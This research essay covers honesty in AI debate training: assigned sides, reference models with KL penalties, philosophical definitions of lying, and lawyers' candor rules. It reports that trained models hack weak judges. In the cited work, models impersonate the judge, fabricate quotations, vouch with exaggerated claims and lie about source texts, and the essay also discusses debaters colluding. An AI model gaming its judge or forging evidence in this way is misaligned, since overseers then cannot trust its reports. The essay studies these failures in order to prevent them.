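# What honesty means for a reference model that must argue an assigned side in debate

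## How does debate training use assigned sides and a reference model?

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot reliably answer. Two language models argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or another model, usually a weaker one. The judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. The training program then adjusts the models so that winning arguments become more likely and losing ones less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it try things and rewarding what works. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea.

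Debate training addresses a problem of supervision. A person can score a model's summary of a short article but may be unable to tell whether a long proof or a research plan is sound. A model rewarded for satisfying that person can learn to produce work that only looks right. A second model of equal ability might find a flaw in that work and point it out. The human judge then has to follow an argument about the flaw, which is easier than finding it.

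### The basic game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides who won, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and never covers beaches or prices. If both players are strong, the line they follow is evidence about the ones they avoided, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about the quality of the opening move.

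After training, nobody has to run the debate. A user asks a question and takes the opening answer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, therefore rates a debate format by the accuracy of the model that proposes answers rather than the judge's.

Debate training depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," as Irving and colleagues put it. If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and training should push them towards it; otherwise, training produces skilled persuaders. Irving and colleagues described the claim as empirical and tested it in a toy experiment. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels that the programs took turns revealing. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither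 could lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time; after a debate, it sided with the truth on 88.9% of the images. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the judge sided with the truth on 74.4% of the images.

Results with people and language models are more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known science and technology. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. They did not improve under consultancy, a comparison set-up in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some got worse.

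Those debaters were existing models that nobody had trained to win. Training adds the risk of judge hacking, where a debater may learn to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward.) They trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept climbing while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Well before the end of training, nearly all its answers contained text impersonating the judge or an opposing debater. With an opponent, accuracy reached about 75%, two points above the peak without an opponent, and stayed there. But the opponent needed a word limit, because in preliminary runs without the limit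 it hacked the judge too, winning almost every debate with the long critiques the judge favoured.

### Three ways to get a side

In an invented case, two debaters argue over whether a captain knew that his ship was damaged before he sailed. The ship's log contains a request for repairs from the day before departure, but a letter by the captain calls the ship sound. The true answer is that he knew. Both debaters have read the log and the letter, while the judge sees only what they quote. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters under similar conditions, with questions about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations.

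A debate needs someone to argue each side, and the simplest way to arrange that is to tell each debater which side to take. Carro and colleagues' prompts name the statement to defend, forbid the debater to concede, and require it to keep to its line of reasoning "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge". The researchers assigned sides because developers tune current models to be truthful, and two truthful debaters might drift towards the same position in different words, leaving the judge nothing to decide. Training has also used assigned sides. Kenton and colleagues note that Arnesen and his co-authors, and Radhakrishnan in 2023, had debaters argue for the incorrect answer half the time.

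A side can also come from the reward. Kenton and colleagues had one debater, the proposer, answer the question and another, the critic, respond to the answer. They polled the judge eight times. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If the proposer answers that the captain knew, the critic does well only if the judge rejects that answer, so the critic's side is "no". Kenton and colleagues describe their format as one without assigned sides, which is true of the rules, but the incentive still assigns one. Their results support this. In one version of the critic's prompt, labelled "Honest Broker", they asked it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. Early in training this critic often conceded. Late in training it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic they had asked to make the strongest case against the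 solution.

The third possibility, and the one the 2018 proposal had in mind, is free choice. Both debaters may answer that the captain knew and compete over who supports the answer better. Irving and colleagues contrasted this with a courtroom and considered it an advantage that their design rewards nobody specifically for fooling the judge. In their experiments, however, they assigned one player to lie so that they could test their central claim that if an honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the winning strategy and a model trained to play well should learn it. For games between people, they recommended assigning sides at random, since two human players might both prefer to be honest. Assigned lying was therefore a test condition before it became a way of training models. Its use in training raises the new question of how repeated practice at arguing the false side affects the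 model. Formats that keep free choice in training also have problems.

A debater whose side comes from an instruction or a one-sided reward is an advocate. Sometimes the advocate's side will be true. The hard case is the captain's, where the advocate must argue "no" but would answer "yes" if asked directly. Here, a model "believes" an answer only in the sense that it gives that answer when nobody has assigned it a side.

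### The reference model and the KL penalty

The "Honest Broker" prompt shows that asking a model to be honest can have little effect when the reward favors something else. One alternative is to change the reward. Developers who train language models against a fallible judge commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a trusted earlier version of the model, which they keep frozen and call the reference model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this is most often the model just after it learned to follow instructions, though it can be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

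A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and therefore to any complete passage. Each time the model in training writes an argument, the program calculates how likely the reference model would have been to write the same one. If the model in training writes a certain sentence one time in ten and the reference would write it one time in ten thousand, that thousandfold gap reduces the reward. A sentence that both models are equally likely to write incurs no penalty. The KL penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The developer chooses a single number that sets how heavily the penalty counts against winning.

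The penalty is calculated only from probabilities, and doesn't measure truth or whether the judge has understood the argument, so it can only protect good conduct already present in the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying close to a poor reference limits how well the trained model can perform, while loosening the penalty lets the model exploit errors in the reward. The same reasoning applies to honesty, which is why someone would want an honest reference for debate. Suppose the captain's advocate discovers it can win by inventing a log entry that says the repairs were finished, because the judge cannot see the log and believes the claim. The verdict rewards the forgery, but if the reference almost never forges evidence, each forged line incurs a large penalty, which can discourage forgery even when the judge doesn't notice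 it.

Most training from human feedback still uses a reference model as of 2026, according to Lambert's book, but this is changing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty for moving away from the reference model is usually meant to prevent reward hacking, and adds that some recent work leaves it out. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert describes the penalty as disappearing from recipes for training agents. The GLM-5 team removed it to speed up learning, and recent Kimi models had no reference model. In one of Lambert's own projects, he and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they dropped it. He attributes part of the trend to the use of automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, which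 are much harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. That is little reassurance for debate, where the reward is a judge's opinion and experiments have already shown debaters exploiting it.

### An honest model in the advocate's seat

A problem arises when the reference model must also argue an assigned side. For the comparison to make sense, the program must calculate how probable the advocate's words were under the reference model *given the same prompt*. If the prompt is to argue that the captain did not know, the standard is whatever the reference model would produce given that instruction.

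A reference model that only ever states what it believes would, if told to argue "no", decline or quote the log and answer "yes". Nearly every argument for "no" is then improbable under the reference and therefore penalized, even a fair one such as pointing out that the captain's own letter calls the ship sound. With a heavy penalty, the advocate abandons its side and the judge hears the same answer from both debaters. If the penalty is light, the reward outweighs it and the advocate argues for "no", but the reference does little to steer it toward quoting a real letter rather than inventing a log entry, because both are very unlikely under the reference.

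The opposite choice is a reference model that will argue anything, so it can take either assigned side. But if it is about as likely to deny to the judge that the log contains a repair request as it is to quote the letter, the penalty will not discourage the denial. Kenton and colleagues observed this kind of conduct when they made their judge even weaker. The critic routinely fabricated quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem.

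Existing definitions of honesty do not separate the two kinds of argument. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest. They rejected the idea because they had no prior definition of honesty to reward, and the debaters could collude on a pair of consistent lies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe, defines honesty as giving correct answers. This definition suits the model that answers questions. But under it, everything the captain's advocate argues in favour of "no" counts as dishonest, so the definition does not distinguish a careful advocate from a forger.

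Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" and accept that it may lie, since developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest. If they are right, the critic's honesty matters only through its effect on that answer. That effect could be large, because in their experiments one model plays both parts, and training the critic also changes the weights that produce the answer. They also say that debate training has to start with models that are not already misaligned enough to collude, which is another reason the starting model's character matters.

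The captain's case calls for a reference model that would argue "no" from the letter. It might dispute how much a repair request proves, but it would not deny that the request is in the log. Whether such a model is honest depends first on whether arguing "no" is already a lie.

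## Is arguing an assigned side a form of lying?

The captain's advocate tells the judge that the captain did not know about the damage. If it had no side to defend, it would say that he did. The advocate is lying if a lie is any statement the speaker believes to be false. Augustine and Aquinas defined lying this way, and Aquinas accepted that even a joke can then be a lie. No contemporary philosopher defends this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Modern definitions add a condition, such as an intention to deceive or a promise that the words are true, and whether the advocate is lying depends on which condition the definition adds.

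The advocate might state its side ("the captain did not know"), quote a real document ("he called the ship sound in his letter") or forge one ("the log records that the repairs were finished"). The quotation is accurate, so most definitions would not count it as a lie, though it may mislead. A definition useful for debate training has to distinguish stating a side from forging evidence for it.

### Intent to deceive

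The most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is untrue. The comrade is there and the guards arrest him, but the prisoner still lied under this definition.

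Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, apply the same point to debate. They note that earlier experiments equated lying with defending the answer marked wrong, although a debater may sincerely believe a wrong answer or disbelieve a right one. They therefore began by measuring beliefs. They asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions, five times each, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145. They call this method relatively weak, but it records what a model answers when it hasn't been assigned a side. In interpreting their results, however, they treat arguing against a measured belief as lying, which is the old definition without any further condition.

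Under the four-condition definition, an advocate can be lying even if everyone knows its role, because only the speaker's belief and intention count, and the advocate is trying to make the judge believe "no". This holds even if the advocate wants only the judge's vote, because the judge in debate training is supposed to vote for the true answer, unlike the judge of a school tournament, who can vote for the better speaker and keep a private opinion. Carro and colleagues, for example, told their judge to determine "the right stance", so a vote for "no" is as close as a model judge gets to believing "no".

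On the traditional reading, a lie must be told to another person, so nobody can lie to a robot. This would mean that a debater arguing an assigned side to a language model judge isn't lying, but it excuses too much, because even forging the log wouldn't count as lying.

Several philosophers have challenged the intention condition, and Fallis's *Lying and Deception* (2010) discusses their challenge. In Thomas Carson's example, a student who cheated in an exam denies it to the dean. The dean punishes only students who confess, so the student doesn't need the dean to believe him and may even enjoy the dean knowing that he cheated. Carson thinks the denial is plainly a lie. If he is right, lying can't be defined by the belief the liar hopes to produce.

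### Guarantees and assertions

Carson instead defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker does not believe, made in a context where saying it warrants its truth, meaning that the speaker promises, openly or by implication, that it is true. (He is willing to drop the requirement that the statement be false.) His example is two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits. Each knows that the other does this, and each knows that the other knows he does it too. When one of them says "that is the highest I can go", he does not warrant that it is true, so on this definition he is not lying.

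The advocate's statement of its side seems much the same. If everyone knows that an instruction fixed the side, a debater who says "the captain did not know" does not promise that it believes this. A debater who quotes the forged log entry does promise that the quotation is real, at least where the rules require real quotations, because the judge cannot see the log and depends on the debaters to report it. Carson's definition therefore separates the two cases, which the traditional definition fails to do.

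Carson's definition of lying has a weakness that matters for training. It requires the speaker to guarantee that a statement is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this guarantee seems to disappear whenever the listener expects a falsehood, so a notorious liar could not lie to people who distrust him. Carson had made the same complaint about an earlier definition by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, on which a speaker asserts something only if he thinks the listener is justified in taking it as sincere. In debate, Carson's definition would mean that a critic who forged quotations often enough would no longer count as lying once judges expected forgeries. To avoid this, the guarantee has to depend on the rules of the debate, not on how debaters usually behave.

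On Jennifer Saul's definition, a person lies when she says something she believes is false while believing she is in a context where statements carry a guarantee of truth. Saul tests this on citizens of a totalitarian state who recite official falsehoods that nobody believes. She finds it fairly reasonable to say that these are not genuine lies, but calls the case tricky. A debater whose prompt forbids it to concede is in a similar position, except that its listener may well believe what it says.

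Don Fallis at first held that people lie when they say what they believe to be false and think the ordinary norm against doing so is in force. Assigning a side suspends that norm for the assigned position itself, so the advocate is not lying. After other philosophers found counterexamples, Fallis offered two replacement definitions. In one, the liar intends to violate the norm against communicating falsehoods. In the other, the liar intends to communicate something he believes false. The two usually agree, but they seem to differ on the advocate, which breaks no norm but tries to get the judge to accept "the captain did not know".

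Andreas Stokke's *Lying and Asserting* (2013) is the hardest of these accounts to apply. For Stokke, to assert something is to say it and thereby propose adding it to the common ground, the information that people treat as settled for the purposes of their conversation. Nobody has to believe it, which is why the student's denial counts as a lie. The advocate seems to be asserting "no" in this sense, since it asks the judge to treat "no" as settled. But everyone in a debate knows that the question stays open until the verdict, and neither debater has to argue from the other's claim. The advocate's words may therefore add only the information that it is arguing for "no". This second reading fits debate better, but Stokke's definition doesn't require it.

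### Johnson's lawyer and Cohen's distinction

The idea that arguing in a known role is not lying is much older than these definitions. Boswell's *Life of Johnson* (1791) reports that in 1768 James Boswell, a lawyer, asked Samuel Johnson whether legal practice harmed a person's sense of honesty. Johnson thought not, provided that the lawyer stated facts fairly and told the judge no lies. Boswell then asked about appearing to hold one opinion while holding another. "Everybody knows you are paid for affecting warmth for your client," Johnson answered, so it was not dissimulation. He added that a lawyer drops the manner on leaving court, just as a man paid to tumble on his hands goes home on his feet. This last claim is a prediction about habit, and it could be false of language models even if Johnson was right that a lawyer's advocacy in court is not dissimulation.

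Another of Johnson's arguments applies poorly to debate training. He told Boswell that a lawyer does not know a case is bad until the judge has decided it. An argument that doesn't convince the lawyer may convince the judge, and then "you are wrong, and he is right". In debate training, the judge is usually weaker than the debaters, and both of the captain's debaters have read the log. If the judge accepts the argument for "no", the judge is wrong and the advocate could have known it.

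L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes belief from acceptance. Belief is an involuntary disposition to feel that something is true when one thinks about it. Acceptance is a policy, adopted by choice, of using something as a premise when deciding what to say or do in a particular context. A defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the purposes of the trial while believing the client guilty. The captain's advocate can likewise take "no" as a premise and ask what would explain the repair request if the captain didn't know about the damage. Perhaps a mate wrote it and never told him. Arguing this way doesn't change what the model would answer outside the debate, so it can argue "no" without holding contradictory beliefs.

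Acceptance alone doesn't make anyone honest, since a con artist also accepts a false premise and reasons from it. The difference is that the court knows the lawyer is only accepting the premise, while the victim thinks the con artist believes it.

### The quarrel over debating both sides

American college debaters commonly switch sides during a tournament, arguing for a resolution in one round and against it in another. Theodore Roosevelt complained in his 1913 autobiography about contests in which speakers are assigned a position regardless of what they believe. The practice became a national controversy in 1954, when the year's intercollegiate resolution called on the United States to give diplomatic recognition to the Communist government of China. West Point, the Naval Academy and the teachers' colleges of Nebraska refused to argue in favour.

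In *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* (1957), Richard Murphy, who taught speech, argued against switching sides. He held that debate was a form of public speaking and that a public statement was a public commitment. He thought students should study and discuss a question until they knew where they stood, and then speak for that position. In Carson's terms, Murphy believed that speakers guarantee what they say by saying it in public.

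Nicholas Cripe replied in the same year, defending the practice in tournaments, where debating is an educational exercise. Dennis Day went further in 1966, arguing that democratic decisions need every position to be put as strongly as possible, so speaking well for a view one rejects can be a duty. Murphy thought speakers owe an audience their own judgment, whereas Day thought they owe it a full hearing of the question.

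In *Lost Convictions* (2005), a later history of the dispute, Ronald Greene and Darrin Hicks argue that the defenders of switching sides detached students' speech from their convictions about China and asked them to become convinced of the value of debate itself. Greene and Hicks criticized this as a way of forming a particular kind of Cold War liberal citizen. Still, their account suggests what an advocate might be sincere about, if anything. A model could be committed to the rules of the debate, and to answering truthfully outside it, without being committed to its assigned side.

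The comparison with students is limited, because winning a tournament did not change American policy on China. In debate training, the verdict sets the reward, which shapes the model whose answers people will later use.

### Deception without a lie

Even if the advocate is not lying, it still gets a higher reward when the judge ends up believing something false. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* presents Ellin's distinction between lies and deceptions. Deceptions include making true but misleading statements and deliberately withholding information in a way that leads someone to a false conclusion. An advocate that quotes the captain's letter but omits the repair request seems to do both. In a standard philosophical example, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks,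 but she went out with him the night before.

One defence is that the reward depends on the verdict, whatever the truth is, so an advocate assigned "yes" would get the same reward for winning. That is true of the training scheme as a whole, but it doesn't help much in the captain's case, where the advocate wins if the judge believes "no", an answer the advocate itself would call false.

A better defence is that the judge knows the advocate is picking whatever favours "no", and an opponent is there to quote the log. John, by contrast, doesn't know that Mary is choosing her facts to mislead him, and nobody else is there to mention the date.

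An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the judge begins at even odds. An advocate assigned "no" will say "he did not know" whether or not it is true, so a judge who understands the assignment should not change the odds on hearing it. The letter is evidence, though. Suppose such a letter would exist in 80% of cases where a captain was ignorant of the damage and in 40% of cases where he knew, since some captains write reassuring letters about ships they doubt. The judge should now put the odds on "no" at two to one, or 67%. Then the opponent quotes the repair request. If such a request would appear in 10% of the cases where the captain was ignorant and 60% of the cases where he knew, and the two documents are otherwise independent, the odds on "no" fall to one to three, or 25%.

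The letter pushed the judge towards a falsehood for a while, but it is hard to call that deception, because the letter was evidence and the judge gave it the weight it deserved. Leaving out the repair request is also less serious in a debate than in consultancy, where no opponent can supply it. This defence assumes an opponent good enough to find the request and a judge able to weigh it.

A judge that cannot discount for the debater's role will treat "the captain did not know" as testimony from a witness who has read the log. If the judge assumes that such a witness is right nine times in ten, the bare statement moves it from even odds to 90%. That change comes entirely from a mistake about the speaker, and an advocate that benefits from the mistake is deceiving the judge in any ordinary sense. So the answer depends on the judge, and experiments are needed to find out whether actual judges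 treat arguments as testimony. Telling a judge which side each debater is arguing may not be enough to prevent the mistake. The prompt in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments named each debater's stance but did not mention that a debater might disbelieve its stance or that the rules forbade it to concede, though a capable judge could infer this from the word "debate".

The definitions of lying are awkward to apply to this judge. Under Chisholm and Feehan's definition, the advocate could still be found not to be lying, because a judge who has heard about the roles is not justified in trusting it. Under Saul's, the advocate is more likely to count as lying if it realises that the judge is taking its word as a guarantee. Hugo Grotius, writing in the seventeenth century, held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly consented to hear untruths. This fits an informed judge rather well,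 but a judge that does not grasp what it has agreed to has not really consented. Grotius also thought it impossible to lie to children or the insane, because they lack the right to judge freely. By that reasoning, the advocate would not be lying just when its listener was most easily fooled. Other philosophers have objected that definitions of this kind are morally lax, and this case supports their objection.

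It may be more useful to ask whether an argument would be as persuasive if the judge remembered that the debater's side was assigned. "His letter calls the ship sound" would be, but "I have read the whole log and found nothing to worry about" would lose most of its force, because the judge has only the debater's word for it. Ellin allows that deception can be inadvertent, and training reinforces whatever wins, so a debater could learn to rely on misplaced trust without having anything that could be called intention.

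### Advocacy on request in OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers of commercial models have had to decide how honesty fits with requests to argue or play a part. OpenAI sets out its answer in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, the current version of which dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the document as organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

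That wording concerns the model's reports about itself. It allows open advocacy, because a model that argues "no" under a visible label is not reporting what it knows. But if the model falsely claims to have checked the log and found nothing, it misreports what it did and what it knows, whichever side it is on.

The Spec also lets users explicitly override principles at the "user" level, while context alone can override weaker "guidelines". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October revision kept both arrangements. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The rule "Do not lie" was at user level in the February 2025 version, according to Mowshowitz's earlier *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. If it still is, playing a part does not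 suspend the rule unless someone explicitly asks for falsehoods. OpenAI's red lines, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in 2026, also limit requests for persuasion by ruling out the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

This arrangement is close to Grotius's idea of consent, and it works well when the person who asks for the performance is also its audience. A user who requests the best case for a view she rejects knows that the model is performing. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, suggests that a model should state outright when it is being persuasive and when it is not, which would extend the same protection to other readers.

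In debate training, the developer writes the instruction to argue "no", but the judge has to decide what to believe. The developer can assign the side, but that doesn't mean the judge has consented to false reports of the evidence. Nor is the developer requesting false reports by writing "argue that the captain did not know". An advocate can follow that instruction fully and still admit that the log contains a repair request.

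## What may an honest advocate say?

An advocate instructed to argue that the captain did not know could comply by quoting the letter, by forging a log entry, or by quoting the letter and then admitting that the log contains a repair request. A debater is *honest in role* if it keeps to stated limits while arguing an assigned side, and answers truthfully when someone questions it outside the role. How much honesty this requires within the role depends on how strict the limits are.

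American lawyers have written limits of this kind. The American Bar Association, or ABA, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and every state has adopted rules based at least partly on them. According to the preamble, an advocate "zealously asserts the client's position", and can do so and still assume justice is being done when the other side is also well represented. The table lists six requirements for a debater, from loosest to strictest, with the nearest rule for lawyers. Each row adds to the ones above it.

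| Requirement | What it stops the captain's advocate from doing | Nearest rule for lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| The judge knows about the assigned side | Posing as a neutral expert on ships' logs | None needed, since the court knows whom a lawyer represents |
| No invented evidence | "The log records that the repairs were finished" | 3.4(b) and 3.3(a)(3) |
| No statement of fact the debater knows to be false | "The log never mentions repairs" | 3.3(a)(1) |
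| No personal vouching | "I have read every page and I am sure he did not know" | 3.4(e) |
| Disclosure of damaging evidence | Quoting the letter and keeping quiet about the repair request | 3.3(a)(2) and 3.3(d), in part |
| Concession when there is no case | Arguing "no" with nothing to support it | 3.1 |

### Telling the judge about the role

If the only requirement is that the judge knows about the advocate's role, the advocate may say anything, including forgeries. Knowing the role still helps the judge, who can stop treating the advocate's claim that "the captain did not know" as testimony. But what the judge is told about the role must be accurate.

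In their debates over mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues warned the judge that the critic is "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct". This was false for the critic they had prompted to be an "Honest Broker", which they had told to confirm correct solutions. A judge that believed the warning would discount this critic's objections too much, at least until training overrode the prompt and made the warning roughly true.

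In another test, they prompted a critic to bring about the wrong verdict, which meant defending the proposer whenever the proposer was wrong. The judge had its usual prompt. A false notice is probably worse than none here. To a judge that thinks the critic is looking for flaws, "I find nothing wrong with this solution" sounds like a reluctant admission, and it might be the most persuasive lie available. A useful notice would therefore identify the verdict the debater is trying to get and, if different, the one it is rewarded for.

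### Real evidence and verified quotation

Under the second requirement, the advocate may still quote the letter, leave out the log and claim to be certain, but it may not make up a document. Model Rule 3.4, quoted in the ABA's *Fairness to Opposing Party & Counsel* (2022), forbids a lawyer to falsify evidence or help a witness testify falsely.

This protects honest advocates as well as the judge. In the earlier example, 80% of ignorant captains and 40% of those who knew sent reassuring letters, so a letter moved the judge to 67% on "no". Suppose advocates for "no" forged a letter in half of the cases that lacked one, and the judge could not tell which letters were forged. Letters would then appear in 90% of the cases where the captain was ignorant and 70% of the cases where the captain knew, so a letter should move the judge only to 56%. If advocates always forged the missing letter, every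 case would have one, and the judge should ignore even the real letters.

A program can enforce part of this rule. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued over short science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Up to 250 of the 750 characters in each turn could be certified quotations, which the interface highlighted in yellow so that the judge knew they were word for word. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were language models, and a similar tool compared each quotation with the story and labeled it verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. A debater could still invent a quotation, but a judge that followed its instructions would ignore it.

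Such a check would have been useful in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge, where the critic routinely fabricated quotations. The judge could see the problem and the proposer's solution but was still easily swayed. Simple text matching would have checked quotations from those two texts better than the judge did.

Debaters in mathematics can also cite results that no text in the debate can confirm. Kenton and colleagues warn their judge that the proposer may cite results that do not exist, and instruct it to mark a solution incorrect if the solution relies on an advanced outside result without proving it. This rule prevents the proposer from using some legitimate shortcuts, but the judge no longer has to guess which theorems are real.

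Matching a quote to the source shows only that the words appear there. If the log contained the sentence "no damage to report below decks, but the hull is leaking", an advocate could quote "no damage to report" and the tool would verify it. The opponent has to quote the rest of the sentence.

### Known falsehoods

The statement "The log never mentions repairs" contains no quotation for a program to check, but the third requirement rules it out because the advocate has read the log and knows the statement is false. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, that state's version of Model Rule 3.3, likewise forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court. It also requires the lawyer to correct any earlier false statement that was material. *Candor in Context* explains that this duty applies whenever a lawyer addresses a court, even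 if the lawyer represents only himself.

One of the debates run by Michael and colleagues shows why the requirement has to apply to statements, whichever side the speaker is on. The debate was about a story in which Perat, a telepath, examines the mind of Evelyn, a spy. The question was whether Perat read her true thoughts and then manipulated her, or trusted her because she had fooled him. The second answer was correct, and the debater assigned to it had a good quotation, in which Perat accepts Evelyn "at her own face value, as supplied by her false memories".

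The opponent then said that in one scene Perat makes Evelyn shoot her father. The debater with the correct answer replied that another woman had fired the shot, and promised evidence in the next turn. At first this worked, and the judge put 75% on the correct answer. But the promised evidence was a certified line that mentions "the woman" without naming her, and the opponent kept insisting that only Evelyn and Perat were on the balcony. The judge lowered the figure to 33% and finally to 1%, commenting that the debater had given no evidence that a second woman was there.

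Michael and colleagues report that the debater had decided to lie and lost because the opponent exposed the lie. They call whoever has the correct answer the "honest debater", so the transcript appears under the odd heading "Honest debater lies". The heading is a good argument against the label, which applies to a debater who lied about the story but not to the opponent who exposed the lie while defending a false answer.

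The case also shows that punishing a lie can lead a judge to the wrong verdict. Irving and colleagues originally proposed that judges automatically vote against a debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule, partly because debaters make innocent mistakes, but their judges still usually voted heavily against a debater caught in an obvious lie. In 8% of the debates that ended in the wrong verdict, the debater with the correct answer had been caught saying something false. Michael and colleagues expect penalizing lies to become more useful as debaters improve, which seems plausible, since a strong debater with the correct answer should rarely need to lie.

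A harder problem is that this requirement may forbid the advocate's side itself. If the advocate would say outside the debate that the captain knew, then "the captain did not know" looks like a known falsehood, and the advocate has to stop at the third of six steps.

The Nebraska Judicial Branch's rule for lawyers distinguishes knowledge from belief. A lawyer may not offer evidence he knows to be false, but he may offer evidence he only reasonably believes to be false. The comments add that a lawyer "cannot ignore an obvious falsehood", so he cannot claim ignorance by refusing to draw conclusions. They also ordinarily treat the claims in court documents as the client's, but hold the lawyer to a higher standard for anything he asserts on his own knowledge.

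The captain's advocate may argue against its own inferences, but it may not deny what is in the record. It has read the repair request, so it may not deny that the request exists. It has only inferred that the captain knew about the damage, and that inference could be wrong, so it may argue that the letter suggests he did not know. This doesn't deprive the judge of any evidence, because an advocate's bare assertion of its assigned side was never evidence.

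An honest advocate has much less room to argue in mathematics. If a critic has checked every line of a valid proof and then says "the answer is wrong", it is denying something it knows about as well as anything can be known. So a standard that leaves plenty to argue about in a dispute over a captain's state of mind may leave almost nothing in a dispute over a sum. Experiments on mathematics problems may therefore make honest advocacy look harder than it is elsewhere.

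### The advocate's own word

Rule 3.4 also forbids a lawyer at trial from claiming personal knowledge of disputed facts, except when testifying as a witness, or giving a personal opinion on whether a cause is just, a witness is believable or an accused person is guilty. Because the ban covers sincere opinions too, a lawyer who is certain that the client is innocent may not tell the jury so.

This makes sense for debaters as well. Either of them can write "I am certain", and a weak judge cannot tell which one means it. If the captain's advocate drops "I am sure he did not know" and keeps "his letter calls the ship sound", the judge loses only a sentence it should have discounted anyway. The debater arguing "yes" also has to drop its statements of certainty, even though it is right.

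Some prompts already partly ban vouching. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer not to state the outcome of the debate or recommend a winner when it answered a critique, but they did not give the critic the same instruction. In their post about the experiment, they describe the critic using bold type and capitals and demanding that the judge reject a solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". A ban on vouching would remove the demand and the adjectives, leaving the critic to describe the flaw.

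### Volunteering the damaging evidence

So far the captain's advocate can still quote the letter and wait for its opponent to find the repair request. Lawyers can often do the same. Rule 3.3 requires them to disclose *legal authority* that goes directly against their client, if it comes from the jurisdiction that governs the case and the other side has not mentioned it. It imposes no general duty to volunteer unhelpful facts, since the other side is there to present them. A lawyer for the captain would have to mention a binding precedent against him but could leave the log to the opponent. (Rule 3.4 separately requires a diligent effort to hand over evidence that the other side properly requests before trial.)

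The rule is different in an *ex parte* hearing, where the judge hears only one party. The Nebraska Judicial Branch requires the lawyer in such a hearing to reveal all the material facts he knows that would help the court make an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse".

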